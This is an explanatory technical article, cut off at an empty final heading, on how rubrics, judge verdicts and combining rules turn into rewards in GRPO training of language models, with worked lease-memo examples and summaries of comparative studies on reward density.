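# Rubric Granularity, Reward Density and Judge Consistency in Reinforcement Learning

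## How does a rubric become a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try tasks, scoring each try, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the model has learned to predict text, often to improve it at work that takes several steps, such as fixing software or filling in a spreadsheet. Training takes place in an *environment*, which consists of the setting where the model attempts tasks and the grader that scores the attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for the research institute Epoch AI, describe environments including a code repository with a bug and a working clone of Excel. They cite a September 2025 press report that the AI developer Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

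A short program can grade some tasks by running repaired code against a set of tests or comparing a number with the right answer. It can't grade a legal memo or a treatment plan this way, so developers can instead use a *rubric*, a list of written criteria, often weighted, that a good answer should meet. A second language model, the *judge*, reads the answer and gives a *verdict* on whether it meets each *criterion*. The verdicts combine into a single number, the reward, which determines how training changes the model that wrote the answer.

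### One task and four attempts

In an invented example, the prompt contains a 40-page commercial lease and an email from the tenant, a baker who wants to leave the premises early. The *policy* (the model being trained) has to write a one-page memo of advice. There is no answer key, because many different memos would serve the baker well, but a property lawyer can list what a good memo should contain and how much each item matters. She writes five criteria and gives the last one a negative weight because it describes a mistake.

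The policy then writes four memos from the same prompt. Each complete try is an *attempt*, or rollout. The memos differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. The judge answers yes or no on every criterion for every memo, which makes twenty verdicts.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C | Memo D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. States that the tenant may end the lease on 30 June 2028 | 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
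| 2. States that the tenant must give six months' written notice | 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3. Gives the early-exit fee as £18,000 | 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4. Warns that unpaid rent cancels the right to leave early | 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| 5. Cites a clause that the lease does not contain | −2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Weighted sum | | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Reward | | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

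The last row comes from a weighted sum:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

Here *k* is the number of criteria, *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *c* is 1 if the verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. Memo B, for example, gets 4 and 3 points for the first two criteria and loses 2 for the invented clause, which leaves 5 out of a possible 10. The denominator counts only the positive weights, so a faultless memo scores 1. Including the −2 would make the denominator 8, and a faultless memo would score 1.25.

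Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, deal with mistakes another way. They phrase each pitfall as something to avoid ("The response avoids misinformation"), give it a positive weight and divide the points earned by the sum of all the weights. The lawyer's fifth criterion would then read "cites only clauses that the lease contains", with a weight of 2 and a new total of 12. The four rewards become 0.92, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.33. A blank page now earns 0.17, because it cites no false clause.

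A judge can give partial credit instead of a yes or no. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge is prompted to write a short rationale and then give a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, has the judge score each criterion from 0 to 4 and takes the weighted mean. That mean makes up half of the final reward, and separate scores for format, citations and use of the search tool make up the rest. A developer can also make a criterion a hard condition. OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for an open-source library of environments, includes a "gate" that sets the reward to zero when a required check fails. With a gate on invented clauses, memos B and D would both get 0, however good the rest of their advice.

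### From the reward to the model's weights

A reward of 0.5 means little in isolation. It is a poor result if the other memos earned 0.9 and a good one if they earned 0.1. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training algorithm in much of this work, builds on that comparison. It takes a group of attempts at the same task and computes for each attempt an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, gives the formula in this form:

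$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The group size *G* is four in the example but larger in practice. GLM-5's reasoning training uses 32 attempts per group, and Gunjal and colleagues use 16.

The four memos have a mean reward of 0.5. Their distances from the mean are 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. The squares of these distances average 0.065, and the square root of that, about 0.255, is the standard deviation. Division then gives the advantages:

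| | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C | Memo D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Reward minus mean | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Advantage | 1.57 | 0 | −0.39 | −1.18 |

The training step adjusts the policy's internal parameters to make the words of memo A more likely in response to similar prompts, and the words of memos C and D less likely. Memo B has no effect because its reward equals the mean.

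Every word in a memo receives the same advantage, because the separate verdicts have been combined into one number. Memo D is the only one that warns about unpaid rent, yet the update makes that warning less likely along with everything else in D. Memo B contains two correct statements and an invented clause, and the update neither encourages the correct statements nor discourages the invented clause. Shan and Shao (2026) note in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that rewards for complete responses may hide which part of a response caused its success or failure. The policy learns the value of a single criterion only on average, over many groups in which the attempts that met it tended to score higher.

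Under this formula, negative weights and positively phrased pitfalls produce the same advantages. In the example, positive phrasing adds 2 to every sum and divides by 12 instead of 10. Subtracting the mean cancels the added 2, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale. Without that second step, the choice affects the advantages. GLM-5 only subtracts the mean when training on multi-step agent tasks, so the positively phrased rubric would shrink every gap between the memos' advantages by a sixth.

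If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is 0. Suppose the lawyer had insisted on a reward of 1 for a faultless memo and 0 for any other. All four memos fall short somewhere, so all four earn 0. The mean is also 0, so each reward minus the mean is 0. (The standard deviation is 0 as well, and training code commonly adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Four faultless memos would also have advantages of 0. In either case, the policy learns nothing from comparing the four memos, even though it had to write them and the judge had to read them.

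### Why developers turned to rubrics

Developers generally prefer to check answers with a program when they can. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the usual practice shortly before rubrics spread. DeepSeek's developers used rules wherever possible because rules resist manipulation. For mathematics, they required the final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could check it. For programming problems, they used a compiler to run test cases. For tasks with no definitive answer, such as creative writing, they used a reward model, a network that learns from examples of preferred and rejected answers to score new ones.

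Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models of this kind pick up superficial features, such as length and formatting, and need many human comparisons. These models also give a score without explaining it. A rubric puts the standard in writing, so a lawyer or doctor can read it and object to it. Gunjal and colleagues place rubrics between the two older methods and note that a checkable answer is a rubric with one criterion. Some tasks are only partly checkable. Software has tests, but one researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while some make better engineering trade-offs. A rubric can address those differences, but the developer then has to trust a judge to recognize them.

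Training on written standards is older than the current rubrics. Shan and Shao trace it back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. A model gave feedback on answers according to a fixed set of principles, which applied to every prompt. Rule Based Rewards, which OpenAI researchers published in 2024, turned combinations of natural-language rules directly into rewards, mainly to control safety behaviour. Meanwhile, rubrics for individual tasks had become common in evaluation, as in HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with detailed rubrics by physicians. In 2025 several groups, including Gunjal and colleagues, began using such task-specific rubrics in training. This allowed much more precise criteria, such as "gives the early-exit fee as £18,000" rather than "be helpful", but it also created far more work because every task needed its own rubric. Gunjal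 and colleagues had language models write the rubrics from reference answers, with 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. At 16 attempts per prompt, a judge that assesses each criterion separately has to give between 112 and 320 verdicts before the policy learns anything from that prompt.

### What developers disclose

It is hard to tell how much the leading developers train on rubrics. In an August 2026 survey, Shan and Shao name four models whose technical reports suggest rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation: Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. They add that developers often document these practices only in part. The developers' accounts of their own models differ considerably.

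*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the clearest case. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model and prepared "rubric-guided RL data". A generative reward model, which reasons in text before it scores, evaluates the attempts. This judge is the policy itself, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek applies GRPO to a series of specialist models and then trains the final model to imitate more than ten of them, so any effect of the rubrics reaches the final model indirectly. DeepSeek states that the arrangement makes scoring "highly robust" and needs only a small set of human annotations. The passage doesn't include measurements to support this, the length of the rubrics, or the rate at which the model's verdicts match those of experts. Because the policy and the judge are the same network, a misunderstanding of the task could well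 affect both the answer and its grade, which makes the missing comparison with experts more important.

The Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI reports using rubrics differently, to select training data for its model K2. The team simulated large numbers of tasks in which the model had to operate software tools, and gave each task a rubric. A judge compared each attempt with the rubric, and its verdict decided whether the attempt entered the data for later training, so there was no advantage to compute. K2's reinforcement learning for open-ended requests also uses rubrics, but there K2 compares its own responses in pairs against them instead of summing verdicts on a single response.

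The GLM-5 report describes three broad aims for general reinforcement learning (correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality) rather than a weighted list of criteria for each prompt. Shan and Shao include the model because its developers set several criteria for chat and role-playing data, such as creativity and consistency over a long dialogue. The rewards combine fixed rules with two kinds of reward model. The developers report that scores from the generative kind are harder for the policy to exploit than those from the other kind, but vary more. For Qwen3, Shan and Shao give only a citation.

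Barber and Denain's interviews provide indirect evidence about the American laboratories. They name a language model judging against a rubric as one of two typical automated graders, along with the unit test, but do not say which laboratory uses which. It seems safe to conclude that rubric rewards are used beyond academic experiments. Outsiders still know little about what share of training these rewards account for or how finely developers divide their criteria.

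Both questions matter because the lawyer's five criteria could as easily have been two or twenty. Finer criteria distinguish more attempts from one another, but each criterion also adds a decision that the judge must make for every attempt and can get wrong.

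## How does the granularity of the criteria set the density of the reward?

*Granularity* is how finely a rubric divides the requirements of a task into separate criteria. *Reward density* is how often, and how finely, the reward distinguishes attempts at the same task. Splitting a requirement into several criteria usually makes the reward denser, and we can roughly estimate how much with simple probability.

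### Two senses of density

Researchers use "dense reward" in two senses. In rubric training, it usually means that a whole attempt can receive many different scores, so a memo may earn 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2 instead of only 1 or 0. In work on long tasks, it often means that rewards arrive more frequently within an attempt, for example after each step of a proof. Shan and Shao distinguish the two. A goal can be split into checklist items without changing the text being scored, but a step-level reward scores each step separately, so someone has to decide what counts as a step.

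The two kinds of density have different effects on the update. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) writes the credit that training gives to word *h* of attempt *g* as

$$c_{g,h} = A_g + w_{g,h}$$

where *A* is the advantage of the whole attempt and *w* is an adjustment for that particular word. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be only part of a word.) A finer rubric changes only *A*, so a low total would still count against the sound warning in memo D of the lease example. With a step-level reward, training can encourage that warning and discourage the invented clause in the same memo.

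A rubric can supply this second kind of density if the judge also points to the evidence for each verdict. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images. The judge gives a verdict on each criterion and, where it can, returns the sentence that supports it. Training then compares the attempts on each criterion separately and applies the result only to the text up to the end of that sentence. Step-level rewards can also help when all attempts have the same outcome. In that case, *TRCA* (2026), which deals with agents on long tasks, sets the outcome advantage to zero and leaves the scores for individual steps as the main signal.

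Most rubric rewards remain a single number per attempt. Their density therefore depends on how often the attempts in a group receive different numbers.

### How often does a whole group tie?

A *no-signal group* is one in which all the attempts receive the same reward, so every advantage is 0. Suppose first that the reward is either 1 or 0, and that each attempt earns a 1 with probability *p*. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the chance that a group of *G* attempts carries no signal:

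$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The two terms are the probabilities that every attempt in a group succeeds and that every attempt fails. With eight attempts and a success rate of 10%, they sum to 43%, nearly all of it from groups in which every attempt fails. At a success rate of 50%, the sum is under 1%.

An *all-pass reward* is 1 if an attempt meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose a task has 20 independent criteria, so that meeting one doesn't change the probability of meeting another. If the policy meets each criterion 90% of the time, an attempt passes with probability 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12%, and 35% of groups of eight attempts contain no pass. If it meets each criterion 70% of the time, fewer than one attempt in a thousand passes and over 99% of groups contain no pass. Larger groups are more likely to contain a pass, but at the 70% rate a developer would need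 almost 870 attempts for an even chance of seeing one, and Bansal and colleagues note that the computation required rises in proportion to group size.

Training code can also deal with no-signal groups without changing the grading. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several methods. DAPO detects these groups and samples replacements, GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them, and RL-ZVP derives an advantage from how uncertain the policy was about each word. The first two methods save effort, but they also set aside the tasks on which every attempt fails, which may be the ones the developer most wants the policy to learn. The uncertainty that RL-ZVP uses doesn't indicate which failed attempt came closest to succeeding.

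A *fractional reward*, the weighted share of criteria met, does compare failures. Surge AI, a company that builds training data and environments, gives the example of one response that satisfies 28 of 30 criteria and another that satisfies 15. Both earn 0 under an all-pass reward, while a fractional reward pays 0.93 and 0.5. With *k* independent criteria of equal weight, the attempts tie only if all of them meet the same number of criteria:

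$$P(\text{no signal}) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \left[ \binom{k}{j} p^{j} (1-p)^{k-j} \right]^{G}$$

*p* is the chance of meeting a single criterion, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that one attempt meets exactly *j* criteria. The table applies both formulas to groups of eight.

| Criteria | 90% each: all-pass | 90% each: fractional | 70% each: all-pass | 70% each: fractional | 5% each: all-pass | 5% each: fractional |
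|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 29% |
| 10 | 3.3% | under 0.1% | 80% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 35% | under 0.1% | 99.4% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Adding criteria always reduces ties in the fractional columns, and it can reduce them at first in the all-pass columns. When the policy meets each criterion 90% of the time, most ties on a single criterion are groups in which every attempt succeeds. A longer list makes these ties less common by lowering the chance of success toward 50%. Beyond that point, almost every attempt fails and ties become more common again.

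With three criteria, ties in the fractional score are rare when the policy meets each criterion 70% of the time, but they still leave 29% of groups without a signal when it meets each one 5% of the time. Keeping ties below 1% takes two criteria at a 70% success rate, twelve at 5% and 58 at 1%. When success is rare, nearly all ties are groups in which no attempt meets any criterion, so the number of criteria needed rises roughly in inverse proportion to the success rate. The formula is symmetric, so 66% of groups also tie on a single criterion that the policy meets 95% of the time, but the developer has less to gain there because the policy can already do most of the task.

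In these figures, the success rate stays fixed as the list grows, but in practice splitting a criterion makes each part easier to meet than the whole. Suppose the policy meets the criterion "advises correctly on ending the lease" 5% of the time, which leaves 66% of groups tied. If the lawyer divides it into three independent parts of equal difficulty, the policy meets each part about 37% of the time, because 0.37 cubed is 0.05. The share of groups tied then drops to under 0.2%. Three separate requirements, each as hard as the original, would still leave 29% of groups tied.

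Even when whole groups of attempts no longer tie, finer criteria still help by making ties between pairs of attempts less likely. With three criteria, each met 70% of the time, two attempts have a 35% chance of the same score, and with twenty criteria the chance is 14%. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) notes that a pass/fail check has at most two reward levels, while a rubric can rank bad, partial and nearly complete answers, which matters most early in training. The weights also affect the number of levels. The lawyer's five criteria allow 32 patterns of verdicts, which her weights turn into 13 different sums. Equal weights, with a deduction of 1 for the invented clause, would produce only six.

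A developer can also get more levels from the same criteria by recording how confident the judge is. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the log of the ratio of the judge's probability of "yes" to its probability of "no" as a continuous score. With the small model Mistral-7B as judge, averaging these scores put 75% of groups of answers in fully correct order on one dataset. Counting pass/fail verdicts did so for 31%, partly because it produces many ties and the measure treats a tie between unequal answers as an error. The continuous scores break ties, but they also let the judge's confidence influence the reward.

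### How a long rubric can still produce ties

Real criteria are rarely independent. In the lease example, a memo that overlooks the clause on leaving early will probably miss the exit date, the notice period and the fee together. Twenty criteria that are always met or missed together amount to one criterion. At a 5% success rate, they would leave 66% of groups tied, compared with under 0.1% for twenty independent criteria. Three independent blocks of such criteria would leave 29% tied. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises the usual weighted sum for treating a rubric as an unordered checklist and ignoring how the meaning of one criterion depends on another. Splitting "states the notice period" into "mentions a notice period" and "gives it as six months" adds a level of partial credit, because a memo can mention a notice period without giving the right length. Asking for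 the same period in words and again in figures would add almost nothing.

A criterion that gets the same verdict on every attempt contributes nothing either, because subtracting the group mean cancels it. Suppose that the policy always meets 14 of 20 criteria and never meets the other six. The average success rate is 70%, as in the table, but every attempt scores 0.7, so every group ties. In the method of Tian and colleagues, which scores the criteria separately, a criterion with the same verdict for all attempts also has no effect on training. The number of criteria on which attempts differ is therefore a better guide to density than the length of the rubric. That number can shrink during training as the policy learns to meet some criteria every time.

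A dominant weight has a subtler effect, because the rewards differ on paper while training depends almost entirely on one verdict. Take a rubric with one criterion worth 90 points and ten worth 1 point each, and four attempts:

| | Meets the 90-point criterion | 1-point criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | yes | 10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Attempt 2 | yes | 0 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
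| Attempt 3 | no | 10 | 0.1 | −0.88 |
| Attempt 4 | no | 0 | 0.0 | −1.10 |

The four rewards are distinct, but training pushes attempt 3 down almost as hard as attempt 4, even though attempt 3 met ten more criteria. The small criteria matter only when all the attempts get the same result on the large one. In that case, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences. If seven of eight attempts score 0 and one scores 0.01, that one gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1. So a single mistaken verdict on a minor criterion can produce a full-strength update.

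One criterion can also dominate when the written weights are equal. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its "reward gain", which Fan and colleagues define as the gap between the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion and its average score for answers that don't. In their test with Mistral-7B, the gains on the continuous scale averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. Equalising the gains made the rankings worse even with correct labels, partly because it magnified random variation in the scores for criteria with small gains.

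### Surge AI's agent tasks

Surge AI reports how changing the reward affected its training of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from Alibaba, on office-style tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars, file systems and web browsers. A task typically took 25 to 40 or more turns of tool use. Python programs rather than a judge model checked the final state of the files and applications against several criteria, so judge errors don't affect the figures.

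With an all-pass reward, which requires meeting every criterion, only 16.8% of the training tasks produced any reward in four attempts. When Surge AI instead rewarded the fraction of criteria met, using the same checks, that share rose to 82.7%. For a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the all-pass share was 2.4%, and the company doesn't report the share under the fractional reward. The original larger model failed most tasks even with several tries, so Surge AI also addressed this shortage of successes by training it on example solutions before reinforcement learning.

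A group of attempts can earn reward without providing a training signal, because the signal comes from differences in reward within the group. If one of a task's ten checks is that a workbook still opens, and all four attempts pass only that check, each attempt earns 0.1. The task counts towards the 82.7%, although the group provides no signal. Tasks that all four attempts complete perfectly also count towards both percentages. Each percentage is therefore an upper limit on the share of groups that could provide a signal, and the true increase in that share could be larger or smaller than fivefold.

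Surge AI also reports that the average reward per task rose from 0.30 to 0.51. The 0.30 can't describe the same tasks and attempts as the 16.8%, because an all-pass reward never exceeds 1. If only 16.8% of tasks yield any reward, the average over all tasks is at most 0.168. The averages may come from a later stage of training or a different selection of tasks, but the company doesn't explain the difference.

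### A direct count of tied groups

A more informative measure is the share of prompts whose rewards vary within the group of responses, which *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines formally. Bansal and colleagues measured it for a model that rewrites questions so that a search system finds better passages. Before any training, they drew eight rewrites for each question, ran each search once and applied several reward functions to the same results, so any difference in how often rewards tied came from the reward functions alone.

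| Reward | Groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail: does a correct passage appear near the top? | 6.5% |
| Several bands of retrieval success | 17.5% |
| Continuous retrieval score | 41.4% |
| Continuous score combined with a four-criterion rubric | 43.9–44.6% |

The ordering supports the argument from probability, but the levels are lower than that argument suggests. Bansal and colleagues write that a dense reward "almost always assigns distinct values to the members of a group", yet in their own data more than half of the groups tied under every reward. This may be partly because the continuous retrieval score multiplies several factors, one of which is zero whenever no retrieved passage contains the answer, so eight failed searches all earn 0. When searches fail, the rubric could in principle still separate the rewrites by how well they preserve the question, but it added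 only about three percentage points.

Most of the ties under the pass/fail reward seem to come from groups in which every rewrite succeeded. Bansal and colleagues found that all eight rewrites failed in 18% of groups. If that figure and the 6.5% describe the same prompts, all eight succeeded in about three quarters of groups. This is plausible because the original question, without any rewriting, retrieved an answer among the top ten passages 83% of the time. The continuous score broke such ties by distinguishing a correct passage in first place from one in third. The more varied rewards still did not improve the search results in this experiment, so a denser reward does not necessarily produce a better model.

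### Rules for combining the verdicts

The same verdicts can produce a sparse or a dense reward, depending on how the developer combines them. In the lease example, memo A lacks only the rent warning, memo B also lacks the fee and invents a clause, and memo C gives only the exit date. Suppose the lawyer marks the date and the notice period as core criteria.

| Rule | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C |
|---|---|---|---|
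| All-pass: 1 for a faultless memo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All-core pass: 1 if both core criteria hold | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fractional, with the deduction for the invented clause | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Hybrid: half all-pass, half fractional | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Core gate: fractional, but 0 if a core criterion fails | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Veto: fractional, but 0 for an invented clause | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Two groups, each all-or-nothing | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

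*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares training with all-pass, fractional and hybrid rewards. Two answers get the same hybrid reward exactly when they get the same fractional reward, and the hybrid adds a bonus for an answer that meets every criterion. The *Agentic Environments* page from Turing, another company that sells training environments, offers the all-core pass, the share of checks passed and a core gate, which is the default.

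The choice of rule can reverse the direction of training. In a group of only these three memos, memo B's advantage is −0.46 under the fractional rule and −1.18 under the veto. Under the core gate it is +0.09, so training would slightly encourage a memo with an invented clause because memo C did worse. If a developer applies the gate and the veto together, only memo A earns any reward.

Developers add gates because a weighted sum lets easy criteria compensate for a missed essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changes. Under the weighted sum, naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the researchers grouped the same criteria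 and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria, naming an item no longer helped (−0.3 points), but deleting the key recommendation still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points. That reduction grew to 2.2 points when they added a "failure clause" to each group, which names an error that voids the group's credit, and rewrote the criteria as a single description.

The last row of the lease table applies this kind of grouping. The date and the notice period form one group with a weight of 7. The fee, the rent warning and the absence of invented clauses form another with a weight of 5. Memos A and B now tie, because A already loses the second group by omitting the rent warning, and B's invented clause does not lower its reward below A's. This grouping makes the reward less granular even though the rubric still contains every criterion. In the medical experiments, the researchers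 also merged each whole checklist into one all-or-nothing description. In about two thirds of the groups of eight attempts, all eight then received the same reward.

Gates cause a similar problem on hard tasks. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, applies a gate to every mandatory criterion. If the policy meets each of four independent core criteria 70% of the time, 11% of groups of eight attempts contain none that clears such a gate. At 30%, the share is 94%, and the remaining criteria almost never affect training, however finely the developer has divided them. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends that a reward vary whenever answers differ in quality and that it preserve partial credit. A strict gate does neither for the attempts that fail it.

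*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* softens the gate slightly. The reward drops to zero if an attempt fails one essential criterion outright or only partly meets two or more. A single partly met essential criterion leaves the rest of the score intact, which keeps some near misses in the comparison. Because one outright failure still reduces the reward to zero, on a hard task the developer has to keep the list of essential criteria short or start with a policy that can already meet them some of the time.

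## Does a denser rubric reward train better models?

A denser reward improves a model only if the extra differences in reward favour better attempts. Surge AI's increase from 16.8% to 82.7% of tasks with some reward shows that more attempts earned something, but not what the model learned. *ARBOR* (2026) reports a similar count for agents that answer questions by searching. Adding rubric scores to the reward for the final answer produced differing rewards in 32–42% of the groups of attempts that had tied. The number of tied groups fell by 54–61% where every attempt had failed, compared with 18–31% where every attempt had succeeded.

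A developer has to train the same policy at least twice on the same tasks, changing only the reward, to find out whether density itself helps. Few groups have published such a comparison. Most reported successes come from dense-reward runs that had no sparser run to compare against. The controlled comparisons are less favourable to partial credit than those successes suggest.

### A sum of verdicts or one overall rating

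Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. They kept the judge the same and varied the reward. In the first version, the judge gave a verdict on each criterion, and a formula added up the verdicts. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. In the third, the judge used the same scale but saw only the prompt and the answer.

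The single rating with the rubric in view produced the strongest models overall. They scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than models trained with the plain rating, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions (both figures are relative). Training with the weighted sum also improved the original model, but Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights may be brittle.

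This ranking does not follow density. A rating from 1 to 10 allows ten different rewards. A rubric with two essential, three important and two optional criteria and one pitfall, which is close to the average mix in their medical data, allows 42 under their weights, but this finer reward did worse. The two ratings had the same ten values and gave very different results, so the rubric must have helped in some way other than adding reward values, probably by informing the judge. A second set of runs on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, in which the judge always gave a rating from 1 to 10, also suggests this.

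| What the judge saw besides the prompt and the answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer, with no criteria, closed about two thirds of the gap between the first row and the last. These runs are evidence for giving judges specific information rather than for dividing the reward into smaller parts. However, a better-informed judge may also spread its ratings over more of the scale, which would make the reward denser in practice.

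### All-pass against fractional rewards

He et al. ran the most direct test of partial credit. They trained Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, to follow complicated instructions, and changed only the rule that turned the verdicts into a reward. They then measured how often the trained models met every criterion on AdvancedIF, a benchmark the team had built. AdvancedIF covers prompts with six or more instructions, instructions from earlier in a conversation, and instructions in the system prompt, which a developer sets before the conversation begins.

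| Reward in training | Complex prompts | Carried-over instructions | System prompt | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-pass | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-pass reward produced the best average, 4.5 points above the fractional reward. The hybrid reward's published average doesn't match the mean of its component scores, which is 52.8 and would put the hybrid last among the trained models. The published figure is identical to the hybrid's score on complex prompts, so it may be a copying error.

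The fractional reward gave the best result of all on carried-over instructions, 8 points above the all-pass reward, but left the model almost 11 points worse than the original on complex prompts. He and colleagues discuss only the averages. Such large, opposite changes suggest that chance, or something particular to these runs, affected the results, so the 4.5-point difference is weaker evidence than a repeated experiment would provide.

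He et al. offer two explanations for the ranking. AdvancedIF counts a response only if it meets every criterion, so the all-pass reward trains the model on the rule used to score it. They also suggest that errors in individual verdicts add noise to the fractional reward. The second explanation is less convincing on its own, because the all-pass reward depends on the same verdicts, and a single mistaken "no" removes all of that reward but only a small part of a fractional one.

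The fractional reward also had little to offer here because the original model already met every criterion on about half of the benchmark. With six to ten criteria per conversation, it would meet each one roughly 90–94% of the time if they are independent. At such rates, few groups of eight attempts would all receive the same all-pass reward. If the training tasks were about as hard as the benchmark, the all-pass reward was already fairly dense, and partial credit could add only a little signal while weakening the incentive to meet every criterion. We can therefore learn little from this experiment about tasks on which complete success is rare.

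### More criteria or better criteria

Adding criteria is another way to make a reward denser. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on only the essential criteria and another on complete rubrics, and the models scored 34.9% and 37.2% on HealthBench, respectively. This 2.3-point difference is hard to distinguish from variation between similar runs, because the same paper reports 35.9% elsewhere for a run described almost identically to the 37.2% run. Removing the importance labels produced the highest score in the comparison, 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls did not change the score.

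*RuACT* (2026) tests finer criteria more selectively. When a criterion gets the same verdict on every attempt, the method writes narrower "child" criteria that might distinguish the attempts. It also gives the policy model guidance based on criteria that no attempt has met. The average score on the medical tests was 46.86% with the guidance alone and 48.23% with the child criteria added. This gain of 1.4 points is modest, but it comes from criteria chosen because they restored differences within a group. Of the 93,523 child criteria that the judge applied, 64% still received the same verdict on all eight attempts, and the method kept only 21%.

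The content of the criteria can matter even when their number barely changes. *APTER* (2026) compares rubrics written for each question with five generic criteria, such as "logical coherence", under the same training budget. The question-specific rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 47.84 to 50.54. In a related comparison in the paper, such rubrics averaged only four to five criteria, so a longer list is unlikely to explain the gain. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a fixed generic list did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, because it missed what each prompt required.

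The largest reported effect of finer rubrics comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, a collection of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics. They wrote new rubrics for the prompts that Gunjal and colleagues had used and trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each set of rubrics. The HealthBench score rose from 47.7 with the original rubrics to 62.1 with the new ones, and the score on ResearchQA, a science benchmark, rose from 76.7 to 82.5. The RubricHub rubrics average more than 30 criteria for a medical prompt, compared with 7.5 in the original data.

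It is tempting to credit the 14-point gain to those extra criteria, but much else changed as well. GPT-4o wrote the original medical rubrics, while Li and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Their own breakdown of the method shows how much this could matter:

| Method of writing the rubrics | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 writes the rubric directly | 60.9 | 71.7 |
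| Adds writing principles and a sample response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Merges rubrics from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Adds stricter criteria drawn from excellent answers | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Simply asking GPT-5.1 for a rubric already led to a score of 60.9, although apparently on a different set of medical prompts from the 47.7. A stronger model writing the rubric could therefore account for much of the improvement. The last step is the closest to a test of added criteria, because it keeps the existing list and adds to it. It raised the two scores by 1.2 and 3.9 points. The researchers also made the new criteria harder, to separate excellent answers from exceptional ones when an ordinary rubric gave both nearly full marks.

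Adding criteria did not always help. When Li and colleagues added pitfall criteria with negative weights, the HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria.

### Training runs with no sparser comparison

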